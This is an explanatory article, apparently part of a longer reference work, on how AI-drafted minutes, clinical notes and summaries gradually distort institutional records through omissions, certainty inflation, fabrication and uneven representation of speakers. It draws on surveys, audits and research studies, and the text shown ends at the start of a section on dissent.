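# Gradual distortion of institutional records when AI drafts minutes, policies and summaries

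## What institutional records are for and how AI drafts them

Institutional records are the documents organisations keep as evidence of what they did and decided, such as council minutes, social workers' case notes, hospital discharge summaries and company expenses policies. Until a few years ago, people wrote the first draft of nearly all of them. Many organisations now have a large language model (LLM) write the first draft and ask a member of staff to check it. An LLM is an AI system trained on text that writes, summarises and edits text on instruction.

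A reviewer will probably notice a wrong name but may approve a sentence that turns a tentative estimate into a firm one. If many such changes accumulate in an archive, they cause drift, a growing gap between what happened or was decided and the organisation's record of it.

### What a record has to do

Minutes settle what a meeting decided. People remember the same meeting differently, and once the committee has approved its minutes, staff act on them. Minutes also name who must do what and by when, and they let an auditor, a court or a voter find out years later who agreed to a decision and on what grounds. Many readers of a record were not present for the events it describes, such as a member who was ill, a nurse on the next shift, or an adult who asks to see the file that social services kept on her as a child. The wording of a policy is the rule that staff follow, so changing a verb can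 change the rule. Most readers of a summary will never open the longer text, so they miss whatever the summary leaves out.

Records managers usually refer to the international standard ISO 15489-1, *Information and documentation* (2016). It defines a record as information that an organisation or person creates, receives and maintains as evidence and as an asset, to meet legal obligations or in the course of business. The benefits it lists include accountability, informed decisions, support in litigation and the protection of corporate memory. Organisational memory includes the routines and shared beliefs, as well as the records, through which an organisation uses its past in later decisions.

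ISO expects an authoritative record to have four qualities. A record is authentic if the organisation can prove that the record is what it purports to be, and that the purported author created or sent it at the purported time. It is reliable if people can trust its contents as "a full and accurate representation" of the events and can depend on it afterwards. It has integrity if it is complete and unaltered, as Ohio State University Libraries' *Trustworthy Electronic Records* explains, and if anyone who adds to the finished record marks the addition. It is usable if people can find, open and interpret it, and can connect it to the business that produced it.

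AI-drafted minutes can be authentic but unreliable. They may name the right committee and date, carry the chair's signature and have remained unaltered since, yet omit the only objection raised at the meeting. Archivists have long distinguished between the two qualities. *What is an authentic record in the traditional environment?*, a template from the archival research project InterPARES, defines a reliable record as one whose content you can trust and an authentic record as one "whose provenance you can believe". (Provenance is the documented history of a record: its sources, the tools and people that changed it, and when.) Gilliland-Swetland (2002) pointed out that authenticity does not guarantee that a record was accurate or complete when its creator handed it over. To check its accuracy and completeness, someone has to go back to the source, meaning the fullest available evidence of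 what happened or was decided, such as a recording, a checked transcript or the previous text of a policy.

ISO also says that records should be created at the time of the event or soon after, by people with direct knowledge of the facts or by systems that the organisation routinely uses for the transaction. An AI draft can easily meet the timing requirement because it can be ready minutes after the meeting ends. Direct knowledge is harder because the model has only a transcript. The person who signs the record can supply that knowledge, provided they attended the meeting and read the draft carefully.

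### How common AI drafting has become

Paperwork is the main reason for the change. Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025), a report for England's Department for Education, cites a survey of 350 social workers. They worked an average of 45 hours a week, spending 29 at a computer or on paperwork and 11 face to face with children, parents and carers.

Hospitals have adopted AI quickly, mostly through AI scribes, which record and transcribe a conversation and draft a structured note from it. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) estimated from the survey answers of 2,203 hospitals that 73% used scribes in 2025 and 34% used AI to write discharge summaries for patients. Use was lower among family doctors in Britain. In *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues,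 2026), 14% of 1,003 survey respondents used a scribe in August 2025 and another 39% intended to. Australian figures vary with the question asked. Wisbey (2025) reported a poll in which 40% of family doctors were using scribes in their practice by November 2025, up from 22% fifteen months earlier, but The Medical Republic's *How many GPs are actually using AI scribes?* gives 18.7% for doctors who personally use one in consultations.

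The best survey of English councils is the Local Government Association's *State of the Sector* (2025). Among respondents using or exploring AI, 84% did so for corporate functions, a category that includes meeting minutes but also personnel, procurement and finance. Only a third of councils replied, so the figure covers only those that chose to respond. Fenning (2026), in *AI in Local Government*, reviewed 101 published case studies, interviewed people across the sector and found note-taking and transcription among the most common uses. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies data and AI, reported that 85 local authorities were using AI transcription in social care, and the charity CARE has summarised its findings.

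For *AI in corporate reporting* (2026), the UK's accounting regulator, the FRC, surveyed about a hundred people who prepare company reports. Of their organisations, 39% were using generative AI and 31% were trialling it, and more than half of these were drafting narrative sections with it. Boards are more hesitant, or less forthcoming. In *How boards are using AI today*, Cooper and Morrison (2026) found that nearly half of 92 public companies had not formally enabled AI for board work, and most respondents were unsure whether their directors used it anyway. All these figures count organisations or people, so they don't show what share of records began as an AI draft.

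### From speech to filed record

*Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account from the Cleveland Clinic, describes the basic sequence for a medical visit. The tool records the conversation with consent, an LLM converts the recording into a formatted note, and the clinician reviews, edits and signs it. Bussewitz (2026) explained in *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* that the notetakers that join office video calls combine the same parts. A record goes through more steps than these between the conversation and its last reader, and its content can change at almost every one.

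An AI draft starts with the audio, which misses nods, shows of hands and whatever people settled in the corridor before someone pressed record. Recording conditions are often poor as well. The British government is building a tool for housing officers who record on a phone during home visits, sometimes with no signal, according to *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026), a post from MHCLG, the ministry responsible for councils.

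Speech recognition then converts sound into words. The University of Surrey, whose researchers built a recogniser for court hearings, reports that standard tools have turned "inherent vice" into "in your advice" and "my lady" into "melody". CARE reports that one interviewee in the Ada Lovelace research got a transcript about fishfingers, flies or trees when a child had been talking about parents fighting. Readers can spot nonsense like this, but a sentence can still seem plausible when "fifty" becomes "fifteen" or a "not" is lost.

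The software then labels the speakers by dividing the recording by voice and attaching a name or number to each stretch. It can attribute a member's objection to the officer who answered it, or treat two quiet speakers as one. In a survey by Blease and colleagues, 38% of scribe users reported more errors when several patients or carers were in the room. The survey does not separate labelling errors from speech recognition errors, so the figure covers both.

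The LLM now receives the transcript, some instructions and usually a template. Compression, the shortening of a source, is heaviest at this stage and forces a choice of what to keep. An hour of talk at 150 words a minute is 9,000 words, and a 400-word set of minutes is less than a twentieth of that length. The template influences what is kept. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust* says that some tools produce documents in the format used by existing public-sector systems, which is convenient for filing. But a form with a box for "Decisions" and a box for "Actions" has no obvious place for dissent. One family doctor complained to Blease and colleagues that the scribe "makes every consult look the same", and another complained that the notes lose the uncertainty of general practice.

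The draft is the text the AI produces before any person changes it. MHCLG is designing its tool so that no AI-generated content reaches a case record without an officer's review. The officer can restore a lost fact only by remembering it or returning to the recording, and can also introduce new errors or quietly tidy an awkward passage. Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the Ada Lovelace finding that social workers take full responsibility for these tools but differ widely over how accurate the tools are and what human oversight involves. Andrew Reece of the British Association of Social Workers, whom CARE quotes, argued that writing is how a practitioner makes sense of what she has heard, and editing someone else's draft may involve less of that thinking.

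A draft becomes the approved record when a responsible person or body accepts it as official. Approval rarely changes many words, but it allows staff to act on them. A committee may approve minutes from memory weeks after the meeting, and by then several competing accounts can exist. White & Case's *When every word is recorded*, an alert from the law firm, notes that one meeting may produce a recording, a machine transcript, an AI summary and formal minutes, each different in language, attribution and tone. It advises organisations to decide which is official. The legal standing of the others is a separate question.

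Filing adds a title, a date and a classification. If the entry names the clerk and not the software, later readers cannot tell that an LLM wrote the first version. If the organisation deletes the recording on schedule, nobody can check the minute against it. An officer may later look up the decision and copy two sentences into a new report. Increasingly, the record also becomes input to another model. Richwine and colleagues found 33% of US hospitals using AI to summarise patient charts for nursing handovers and 26% for transfers of care, and those charts may already contain AI-drafted notes. The Australian Department of Health (2026) has noted that generative AI outputs affect patient safety and the quality of the data that health systems hold.

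To draft a policy with AI, the drafter usually gives the model an existing text rather than a recording and tells it what to do with that text. For Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), the reporter Steven Hsieh went through 1,974 ChatGPT sessions of Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia. Spell gave the chatbot another county's proposed rules for data centres, asked for a Kingsland version and had a draft in under a minute. Less than three months later, the city council passed the ordinance 3–0, after one member praised it and said he did not know who had put it together.

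### An invented example: two depots

The council in this example, its committee and everything they say are invented. The committee is discussing whether to close two of the council's depots. The operations manager tells members that closing both "could save up to £2 million", depending on what the sites sell for and how far the lorries then have to drive. Councillor Reid objects. Crews on the east side already finish late, she says, and longer journeys will mean missed collections. The chair puts it to the vote, and the committee approves the closures subject to a review in six months. From the transcript, an LLM drafts this minute:

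> Depot closures. The committee considered a proposal to close two depots. The closures will save £2 million. The committee approved the proposal. Action: operations manager to proceed.

The minute is tidy, and a member skimming it a month later might well approve it. The committee did consider and approve the proposal, and it did hear the figure of £2 million. But nobody is now responsible for arranging a review. The finance officer who builds next year's budget will see a saving of £2 million, when the meeting heard that £2 million was the most the proposal could save. If collections on the east side start to fail, the minutes won't show that anyone warned of it, and a member who missed the meeting will assume that everyone agreed.

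### Errors in one record and errors across many

The depot minute omits Reid's objection and the six-month review. An omission is a fact, condition, objection or speaker that is in the source and needed to preserve its meaning, but missing from the record. Leaving out a remark about the heating would not count, since good minutes leave out most of a meeting. Changing "could save up to" to "will save" is certainty inflation, which means restating a hedged claim as more certain than it was in the source. A framing shift is a change in tone, emphasis or evaluation between source and record, even where each stated fact is correct. The depot minute would contain a framing shift if it said the committee "welcomed" the proposal.

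Fabrication means adding something with no basis in the source. According to CARE, a social worker told the Ada Lovelace researchers that a tool had indicated suicidal ideation when the client had never mentioned suicide. One such sentence in a care file could be worse for the client than many missing hedges.

Any of these can happen once by accident. A systematic error tends in one direction, so averaging over many records does not remove it. The error in each record is *b* + *u*, where *b* is a bias that all the records share and *u* is independent chance variation, up as often as down. Over *n* records, the average of *u* shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so a hundred records leave about a tenth of it, but *b* stays the same.

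Suppose a model drops the hedge from 50 of every 1,000 hedged estimates and never adds one. The archive then holds 50 estimates that are firmer than the speakers made them and none that are weaker. A careless clerk who wrongly drops 25 hedges and wrongly adds 25 makes as many mistakes, but someone reading the whole archive would still get a roughly correct picture of how sure the council usually was about its savings.

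Conspicuous errors also tend to be corrected sooner. If the draft had recorded the closure of two schools instead of two depots, a councillor would have complained and the clerk would have corrected it. The total error left in an archive is the number of errors multiplied by their average size and the share left uncorrected. For example, if 1,000 records contain ten glaring errors of size 10 and 95% are corrected, the remaining total is 5. If they instead contain a hundred slight errors of size 1 and 20% are corrected, the total is 80, and none of it cancels out if the errors all distort the record in the same direction.

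Only empirical study can show whether AI drafts lean one way and how often reviewers miss the small changes. Human minute-takers have slants too, but in a council with a dozen clerks, their different habits partly offset one another. A council that uses the same model and template for every committee could lose that protection.

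## Which facts AI summaries leave out

If an hour-long meeting runs to 9,000 words, minutes of 600 words are about one-fifteenth as long. Some of what they omit is filler. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume*, Sood, Gardiner and Condell (2026) had a language model delete greetings, false starts and similar lines from meeting transcripts, which shortened the conversational ones by about 15%. The same cut would leave 7,650 words here, almost thirteen times the length of the minutes. Tighter phrasing can account for part of the difference, but the rest has to come from leaving facts out.

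### The least a summary can lose

Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, describes how far you can shorten a message before its content suffers by a given amount. Arda and Yener (2025) adapted it to summaries in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization*. They define the rate as the summary's length divided by the text's length, and the distortion as a penalty for how badly the summary represents the text. They prove that for any average penalty, there is a minimum rate that no summariser can go below. So if you fix the length, you also fix the smallest possible average penalty. Extra length helps most when the summary is very short, and tends to help less as the summary grows.

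The paper's worked example has four equally likely texts of four characters each. If the summary can be only one character long, the lowest possible average penalty is 0.75. This falls to 0.25 with two characters and to zero with three.

These results depend on the penalties, which someone has to choose. Suppose the minute of the depot meeting from the previous section has room for three facts. The weights below are invented, and each is the loss to a reader if the minute leaves out that fact.

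| Fact | Officer carrying out the decision | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| The committee approved the closures | 5 | 5 |
| The operations manager is to proceed | 5 | 2 |
| The saving could be up to £2 million | 4 | 3 |
| The committee will review the closures in six months | 2 | 5 |
| Councillor Reid objected | 1 | 4 |

No three-fact minute is best for both the officer and the auditor. The officer's best one leaves out the review and the objection, a loss of 3 for the officer but 9 for the auditor. The auditor's best one leaves out the action and the saving, which reduces her loss to 5.

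Nobody gives an LLM a table like this. Its training, the prompt and the template determine what it treats as important, and usually nobody writes those priorities down. To apply their theory to real texts, Arda and Yener turned each text and each summary into a list of numbers and measured the distance between the lists. This measure gives no extra weight to conditions or objections.

### When leaving something out does harm

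As a practical test, a missing fact matters if a reader would act differently on learning it. Omissions are hard to check because the summary contains no faulty passage to inspect (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026, *COVERAGE-TRACE*).

By this test, leaving out a condition or a quantity nearly always does harm. *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (Zhong, Wang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a committee that approved an extension through June 2026. A summary that mentions only the approval is true, but whoever manages the extension can't tell from it when the extension ends.

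Whether a summary should include the reasons for a decision is more a matter of judgement. Someone who only has to carry out the decision can often manage without them. But a rejected applicant may need them to appeal, and a later committee needs them to work out whether the decision still makes sense after circumstances have changed.

Unresolved questions are easy to leave out because they produce neither a decision nor an action. Suppose a member asked whether the council was free to sell the depot sites, and nobody in the room knew. If the minute omits the question, the finance officer has no reason to check before she budgets for the sale.

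The harm from an omission sometimes depends on what else is in the file. Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues tested six AI scribes on simulated visits to a family doctor (*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, 2025). In one visit, three of the scribes left out relevant information about the patient's diet. The raters still marked those notes as good because a doctor could have recorded the diet elsewhere in the chart.

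Capable models disagree about which details matter. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had two leading models grade the importance of the same details from medical consultations. Their agreement was barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two models given a written grading guide reached 0.66, but they were a different pair grading different details. An organisation that wants to count omissions should therefore first write down what its records must contain.

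### The Ontario audit

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) covers, among other things, how the province chose AI scribes for its doctors. The purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran the recordings through their scribes and sent back the notes. Medical professionals judged whether the notes were accurate and complete, and twenty vendors won approval.

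All 20 scribes made errors. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two consultations, and six did so in both. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine fabricated content, such as a referral for therapy, an order for blood tests or a statement that the doctor had found no masses.

These errors had little effect on which vendors were approved. Accuracy of the notes was worth 20 of the 530 points, about 4%, and approved vendors averaged 12 of those 20. A presence in Ontario was worth 159 points. Vendors needed 371 points to be approved, but there was no minimum score for accuracy, so a vendor could score zero on it and still be approved. Supply Ontario rejected the auditors' advice to give accuracy more weight in future, but agreed to set minimum thresholds.

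The vendors also produced their notes offline, without a live demonstration, and signed statements that they had not edited the notes. The auditors pointed out that a vendor could still have processed a recording several times or altered the result. If any vendor did, its scribe would perform worse in a clinic than in the test.

The audit drew two main objections. In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), the consultant Will Falk said that the findings came from purchasing tests of 2024 scribes and showed nothing about current use. He added that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. In Glauser's *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (2026), Henry Li, an emergency physician who helped to develop a scribe, likewise said that older models were much less accurate than current ones and that physicians are responsible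 for verifying their notes.

Falk and Li are right about the age of the systems, and newer scribes are probably better, but they still make mistakes. Fox and colleagues, whose lead author works at the AI evaluation company Composo, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. The most common type of failure was missing or wrong information about allergies and medication. The rate fell to 24.8% when they excluded invented identity details and dates, which a patient's existing record would normally supply.

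The argument that clinicians will correct errors when they review their notes depends on what they notice. The geriatrician Nihal Haque told Glauser that his AI scribe had written Iraq for Iran, and had recorded a patient who took two drinks a week as abstaining. He corrected both errors immediately. Those errors were visible in the note, but if the scribe had left out a remark about low mood, he would have had to remember the remark to restore it. Ontario's doctors had guidance on reviewing their notes, but nobody required them to confirm in the software that they had done so. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended such a confirmation, and Supply Ontario agreed to look into whether it was feasible.

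The audit's main weakness is that it used only two recordings, which is too few to estimate an error rate. A single remark that was unusually easy to miss could account for many of the 17 failures. Some vendors may also have built their products on the same underlying models, in which case the 20 results are not independent. The test still shows that nearly all the approved products could miss something important in a consultation of ordinary length, and that the scoring barely penalised them for it.

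The earlier Toronto test had similar results. Ha and colleagues ran each of four recordings three times, and all six scribes omitted something. The omissions were mostly in the history of the present illness and the patient's social circumstances and lifestyle. One scribe consistently dropped new social details that were directly relevant to the complaint. Perhaps patients tend to mention such things in passing, while a diagnosis or prescription gets a clear sentence of its own.

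### Physicians' ratings of their own notes

The most detailed severity ratings for real visits come from a pilot at the University of California, Davis. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on 31 physicians who used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024 and rated 356 of the drafts. The physicians said that 64 of the rated drafts (18%) left out something they would have included if they had written or dictated the note themselves. They found invented information in 41 drafts, and in 33 they found real remarks that the scribe had included by mistake or attributed to the wrong person.

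They also rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it, from 0 for negligible to 5 for serious and imminent.

| Severity | Drafts with an omission | Example of lost information at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | The patient's use of a supplement, and its risks and benefits |
| 2 | 17 | The condition for continuing a medicine, which became "take for one month" |
| 3 | 12 | A discussion of home safety and a recommendation of assisted living |
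| 4 | 4 | The patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication |
| 5 | 3 | A CT scan that the clinician had discussed |

Most of the omissions were minor, with 45 of the 64 rated 1 or 2. The seven rated 4 or 5 equal 2% of the drafts. At that rate, the full set of 7,545 drafts would have contained about 150 potentially dangerous omissions before editing, though an estimate based on seven cases is uncertain.

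The omission rate may well be higher than 18%. The physicians rated the drafts from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and did not check them against a recording. A fact that both the scribe and the physician missed would not appear in the survey. But some of the 64 may reflect one doctor's preference for fuller notes. The physicians had also volunteered for the pilot, and most rated fewer than the 20 drafts requested. The vendor could supply editing figures for only 960 notes, and physicians left 15% of those unchanged. Many of the unchanged notes may have needed no edits, since two-thirds of the rated drafts raised no concerns.

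These figures are not directly comparable. Ontario's 17 out of 20 is the share of products that failed at least once, while the 18% at Davis is a share of drafts. Other studies report omissions as a share of all errors. By that measure the Davis figure is 45%, and Fox and colleagues cite three human audits with figures between 54% and 86.3%. Omissions are the most common error in all of them, and Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, also describe them as the most common failure in AI summaries of patient records.

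### Council and company meetings

There is less evidence on meetings, and most of it relies on LLM judges, which are language models that score or compare texts in place of human raters. Zhong and colleagues, who work on Cisco's Webex software, summarised 114 meetings with three OpenAI models. LLM judges then checked each summary against a reference list of the meeting's points and decisions. The table gives the share of items missing from the summaries.

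| Model | City council meetings | Company meetings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.5% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 10.4% | 4.3% |

A council meeting had about 30 items on its list, so GPT-5.1 missed about three per meeting and GPT-4.1-mini nearly seven. Some items were included but lacked detail, such as the extension whose end date was left out. Counting those, roughly a fifth of the council items were missing or incomplete in GPT-5.1's summaries. OpenAI has since released newer models, and the improvement across these three suggests that they would miss less.

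The real losses could be larger, because models also wrote the reference lists. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each drafted a list from the transcript, and the pipeline merged the two. People reviewed the lists for the company meetings, but not for the council meetings. If both models missed an objection, it never reached the list, and a summary that omitted it was not marked down. A model that writes longer summaries will also cover more of the listed items, whether or not it chooses them well.

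Sood and colleagues compared AI minutes with human-written ones and got much worse results. They trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on five collections of meetings and counted how many key facts from the human minutes appeared in its version. The average was 51% across all test meetings, nearly three-quarters of which were municipal, and 37% when each of the five collections counted equally. Both figures are probably too high, because when two people rechecked a sample of the LLM judge's decisions and disagreed with it, the judge had nearly always accepted a fact that they rejected.

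Model size probably explains part of the gap between the two studies. The standard used to judge the summaries probably explains some of it too, because a human minute-taker and a model can each make a defensible selection and still differ on many facts. Model size matters to organisations that run small models on their own computers to protect confidential material. Ian Pun, a family doctor in Ontario, told Glauser that he had built a scribe of this kind but also used ChatGPT, which could be more accurate and comprehensive. He removes identifying details from the transcript before using ChatGPT.

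The facts that go missing also differ between council business and medicine. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) compared an LLM's list of the issues at US city council meetings with a list made by hand. The model reliably found the substantive issues but tended to merge or drop routine business, such as announcements of closed sessions and approvals of warrants, which authorise payments. One meeting in Compton, California, had an unusual amount of routine business, and the model matched only 21 of the 35 issues on the handmade list. Someone studying public debate could ignore these omissions, but an auditor would need the missing items to find out when the council authorised a payment.

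Councils' own trials have mostly not examined what AI summaries leave out. The Local Government Association's *Community led innovation in local government* describes a pilot of Minute, the British government's transcription tool, with more than 400 users in 22 councils. Many users said it saved time and improved their work, and councils gave it an average of 8.5 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it. But users can be satisfied with a draft without knowing what is missing from it.

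Omissions are likely to be a common error in AI-drafted minutes, as they are in clinical notes, because a scribe and a meeting tool both shorten a transcript to fit a template. However, the clinical omission rates do not carry over to meetings. A consultation usually has two speakers and a standard set of headings, and the person who checks the note was in the room a few hours earlier. Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* that the important content of a meeting is scattered across many turns, that a remark may make sense only in light of something said much earlier, and that readers differ on what is important. Two of the six medical scribes that Ha and colleagues tested also often failed to tell more than two voices apart. These findings suggest that meetings are harder to summarise than consultations, though nobody appears to have run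 the same tools on both and counted the omissions in the same way.

### Listing the facts before writing

The simplest way to get a summary from an LLM is to give it the transcript and ask for one. The model then has to decide what matters while it is also composing sentences, and nobody sees the facts it passed over. Kirstein and colleagues split the work into separate stages in a method called FRAME:

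1. The model extracts facts from the transcript. Each is a single claim, together with just enough context to make sense on its own. A second pass checks the facts against the transcript, removes unsupported ones and adds any that are missing.
2. The model labels each fact as a decision, an action, an insight or context, and scores its relevance from 1 to 10. About 40% of the facts survive this stage, and the model merges those that overlap.
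3. The model arranges the surviving facts into an outline, with decisions and the highest-scoring facts as the main points.
4. The model turns the outline into prose, using only facts from the list.

For the depot meeting, the first stage should list the six-month review as a separate fact and note that the committee made it a condition of closure. The model can still discard that fact later, but only after scoring it, and a clerk could check the score and overrule it.

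Kirstein and colleagues tested FRAME on recorded meetings from the QMSum collection and simulated ones from the FAME collection. An LLM judge scored how badly omissions harmed each summary, with 5 the worst. When GPT-4o wrote the summary directly, the median score was 3 on QMSum and 4 on FAME. When it followed FRAME's stages, the median fell to 1 on both. Scores for invented content also fell to 1, from 3 on QMSum and 4 on FAME.

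Much of the reduction in omissions seems to come from separating the stages. When the researchers merged stages, for instance by having the model extract and score facts in one step, the omission score went back up to 4. They suggest that a model which has to find and judge facts at the same time does neither properly. The checking pass mattered less. Only 8 of 150 facts needed correction, and removing the check made no measurable difference with GPT-4o. Fox and colleagues found that listing the facts first also helps a model spot omissions in a finished note.

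FRAME still has to leave out some facts because of the length limit. Its summaries were about 250 tokens long, or roughly 190 words, and held about nine main facts and twelve supporting ones. Within that limit, it selects facts better, and its relevance scores let people see and change the model's priorities. It takes more computing time because each summary requires many calls to the model.

The improvement may be smaller than it appears. GPT-4o both wrote and judged the summaries, so its judgments may overlook the same important facts that its summaries leave out. The FRAME summaries also shared fewer words with the human reference summaries than GPT-4o's direct summaries did. Kirstein and colleagues attribute this to a difference in structure, which is plausible because FRAME arranges material by theme, while the direct summaries tended to follow the order of the meeting.

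For institutional records, the bigger problem is in the first stage. The extraction prompt instructs the model to filter out fillers such as "OK" and "Mm-hmm" and hedged statements, giving "Maybe we should..." as an example of the latter. Council members often use such phrasing to raise doubts or suggest alternatives. A tentative proposal removed at this stage never receives a relevance score, so neither the model nor a clerk reading the scores can keep it. A council using this method could change the prompt to keep hedged statements and add a label for open questions alongside those for decisions and actions.

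## Whose contributions reach the record

Software that drafts minutes can omit some people's remarks more often than others', even if nobody intends it. For example, if it discards hedged remarks, it will leave out more from a councillor who starts her sentences with "maybe" than from a blunter colleague. Inclusion bias is the systematic omission of one group's contributions, such as those of people who speak late in a meeting. Misrepresentation means changing what someone said or attributing it to someone else.

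### Similarity scores and reversed positions

Researchers often score a summary automatically by measuring how closely it resembles the source. ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of adjacent words that the two texts share. BERTScore matches each word in one text with the word closest in meaning in the other, so a summary can use different words and still score well. Neither measure checks whether the summary attributes each view to the person who held it.

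Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) illustrate the problem with three invented speakers in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*. John supports spending more on doughnuts, Paul calls the proposal a waste of money, and Ringo would rather buy pastries. The table gives the scores for four summaries of their debate.

| Summary | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore, whole summary | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
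|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's positions reversed | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Accurate paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The summary that swaps John's and Paul's positions contains most of the right words. Its BERTScore is 0.72, higher than the 0.62 for an accurate paraphrase, and the gap is far wider on ROUGE-2. The last column uses the researchers' own measure, which scores what the summary attributes to each speaker and averages the results. The paraphrase scores 0.56 on this measure and the reversed version scores 0.50. Because the difference is so small, the measure is more useful for averages over hundreds of speeches than for checking one set of minutes.

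### Speaking order in the European Parliament

Cunningham and colleagues applied their measure to 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers. They chose old debates because they needed official translations, which the Parliament later stopped publishing. Five models summarised each debate: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5, and two smaller open models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Google's Gemma 3.

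Each speaker is scored in two steps. Another model (Qwen3) reads only the finished summary and lists the issues, positions, arguments and proposals that the summary attributes to her. BERTScore compares this reconstruction with her original speech. If the summary never mentions her, the reconstruction is empty and she scores zero. The score combines recall, which falls when the summary loses parts of her speech, and precision, which falls when the summary attributes things to her that the speech does not support. Three annotators checked the reconstructions for 30 speakers and found them 96% accurate.

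The researchers then modelled how a speaker's expected score, μ, depends on when she speaks:

ln(μ / (1 − μ)) = β₀ + β₁*x* + β₂*x*²

Here *x* runs from 0 for the first speaker to 1 for the last. The table shows the coefficients for summaries written in a single step and the formula's scores for three places in the debate.

| Model | β₀ | β₁ | β₂ | First speaker | Middle | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
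| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.174 | −4.410 | 3.311 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.620 | −2.821 | 2.041 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | −0.016 | −0.841 | 0.438 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Phi-4 | −1.842 | −2.761 | 3.143 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 | −2.369 | −1.830 | 2.134 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

With Claude Sonnet 4, someone who speaks halfway through a debate can expect less than half the first speaker's score. Phi-4 and Gemma 3 gave more weight to the end of the debate and left out many speakers in the middle. GPT-5 was much more even. Its scores slope gently downwards, and its β₂ is the only order coefficient in the table that is not statistically significant, so there is no clear dip in the middle. Haiku 4.5 came out after GPT-5 but has a strong order effect, so newer models are not always more even.

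Some of the effect may come from the debates themselves. Opening speakers often present the proposal or speak for a whole party group, so a fair summary might give them more space, and the formula doesn't adjust for a speech's length or importance. But this can't easily explain why the curve for the same debates is steep with one model and nearly flat with another.

Telling the five models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on the order bias in any of them. It also made GPT-5's summaries less faithful overall, and the expected score of a mid-debate speaker fell from 0.42 to 0.28. Perhaps mentioning everyone left GPT-5 less space for what each speaker said.

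Dividing the work into stages did reduce the order effect in all five models. The model first summarises each speech separately, under headings such as issue, position, argument and proposal. It then writes one combined summary each for the issues, positions, arguments and proposals, and writes the debate summary from those four texts. With Sonnet 4, the expected score rose from 0.17 to 0.26 for speakers in the middle of the debate and from 0.22 to 0.28 for those at the end. The first speaker's score fell from 0.46 to 0.38, so the later speakers' gains came partly from her loss.

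A shorter version of the method, in which the model writes the debate summary directly from the speech summaries, was less reliable. It weakened the order effect in GPT-5, made no significant difference in the Claude models and strengthened the effect in Phi-4 and Gemma 3. With Phi-4, the last speaker's expected score rose to 0.55 while the score for the middle stayed at 0.08. A council that summarises each speech first should still check how well the model covers the middle of the meeting when it merges those summaries.

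### Language and party

Cunningham and colleagues found that speeches in languages with less training data, which they estimated roughly from the number of Wikipedia articles, scored lower than speeches in English. The gap was clearest in the Claude models. In Phi-4 and Gemma 3, scores for mid-debate speeches were already too low for a difference to show. Using the official English translations did not remove the gap, and summarising in stages helped little or not at all. Speaking order had a larger effect than any language.

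The language result is less certain than the one on speaking order, because the scoring compares an English reconstruction with the speech in its original language. Only English speeches are therefore compared within a single language. If the scoring model is worse at matching Estonian to English, for example, Estonian speakers will score lower even when the summary is faultless. The researchers acknowledge that such models perform poorly on less common languages. They also suggest that the official translations, which often passed through a third language, may have lost some content before any LLM processed them.

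The summaries also differed by party. After allowing for speaking order, the researchers found that the Claude models kept more of what left-of-centre members said. Phi-4 did too, but the effect was measurable only when it summarised in stages, because its single-step summaries left out so many speakers from every party. The gap was mainly in recall, so the summaries omitted more of what members of other parties said but did not distort their views more often. Cunningham and colleagues show the language and party effects in charts without listing coefficients. They suspect that the models' training data caused these effects, though differences in how the parties speak may also make some speeches easier to summarise.

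### Dissent and apparent agreement

Many committees deliberately leave speakers' names out of their minutes, but they still need a record of whether anyone disagreed.

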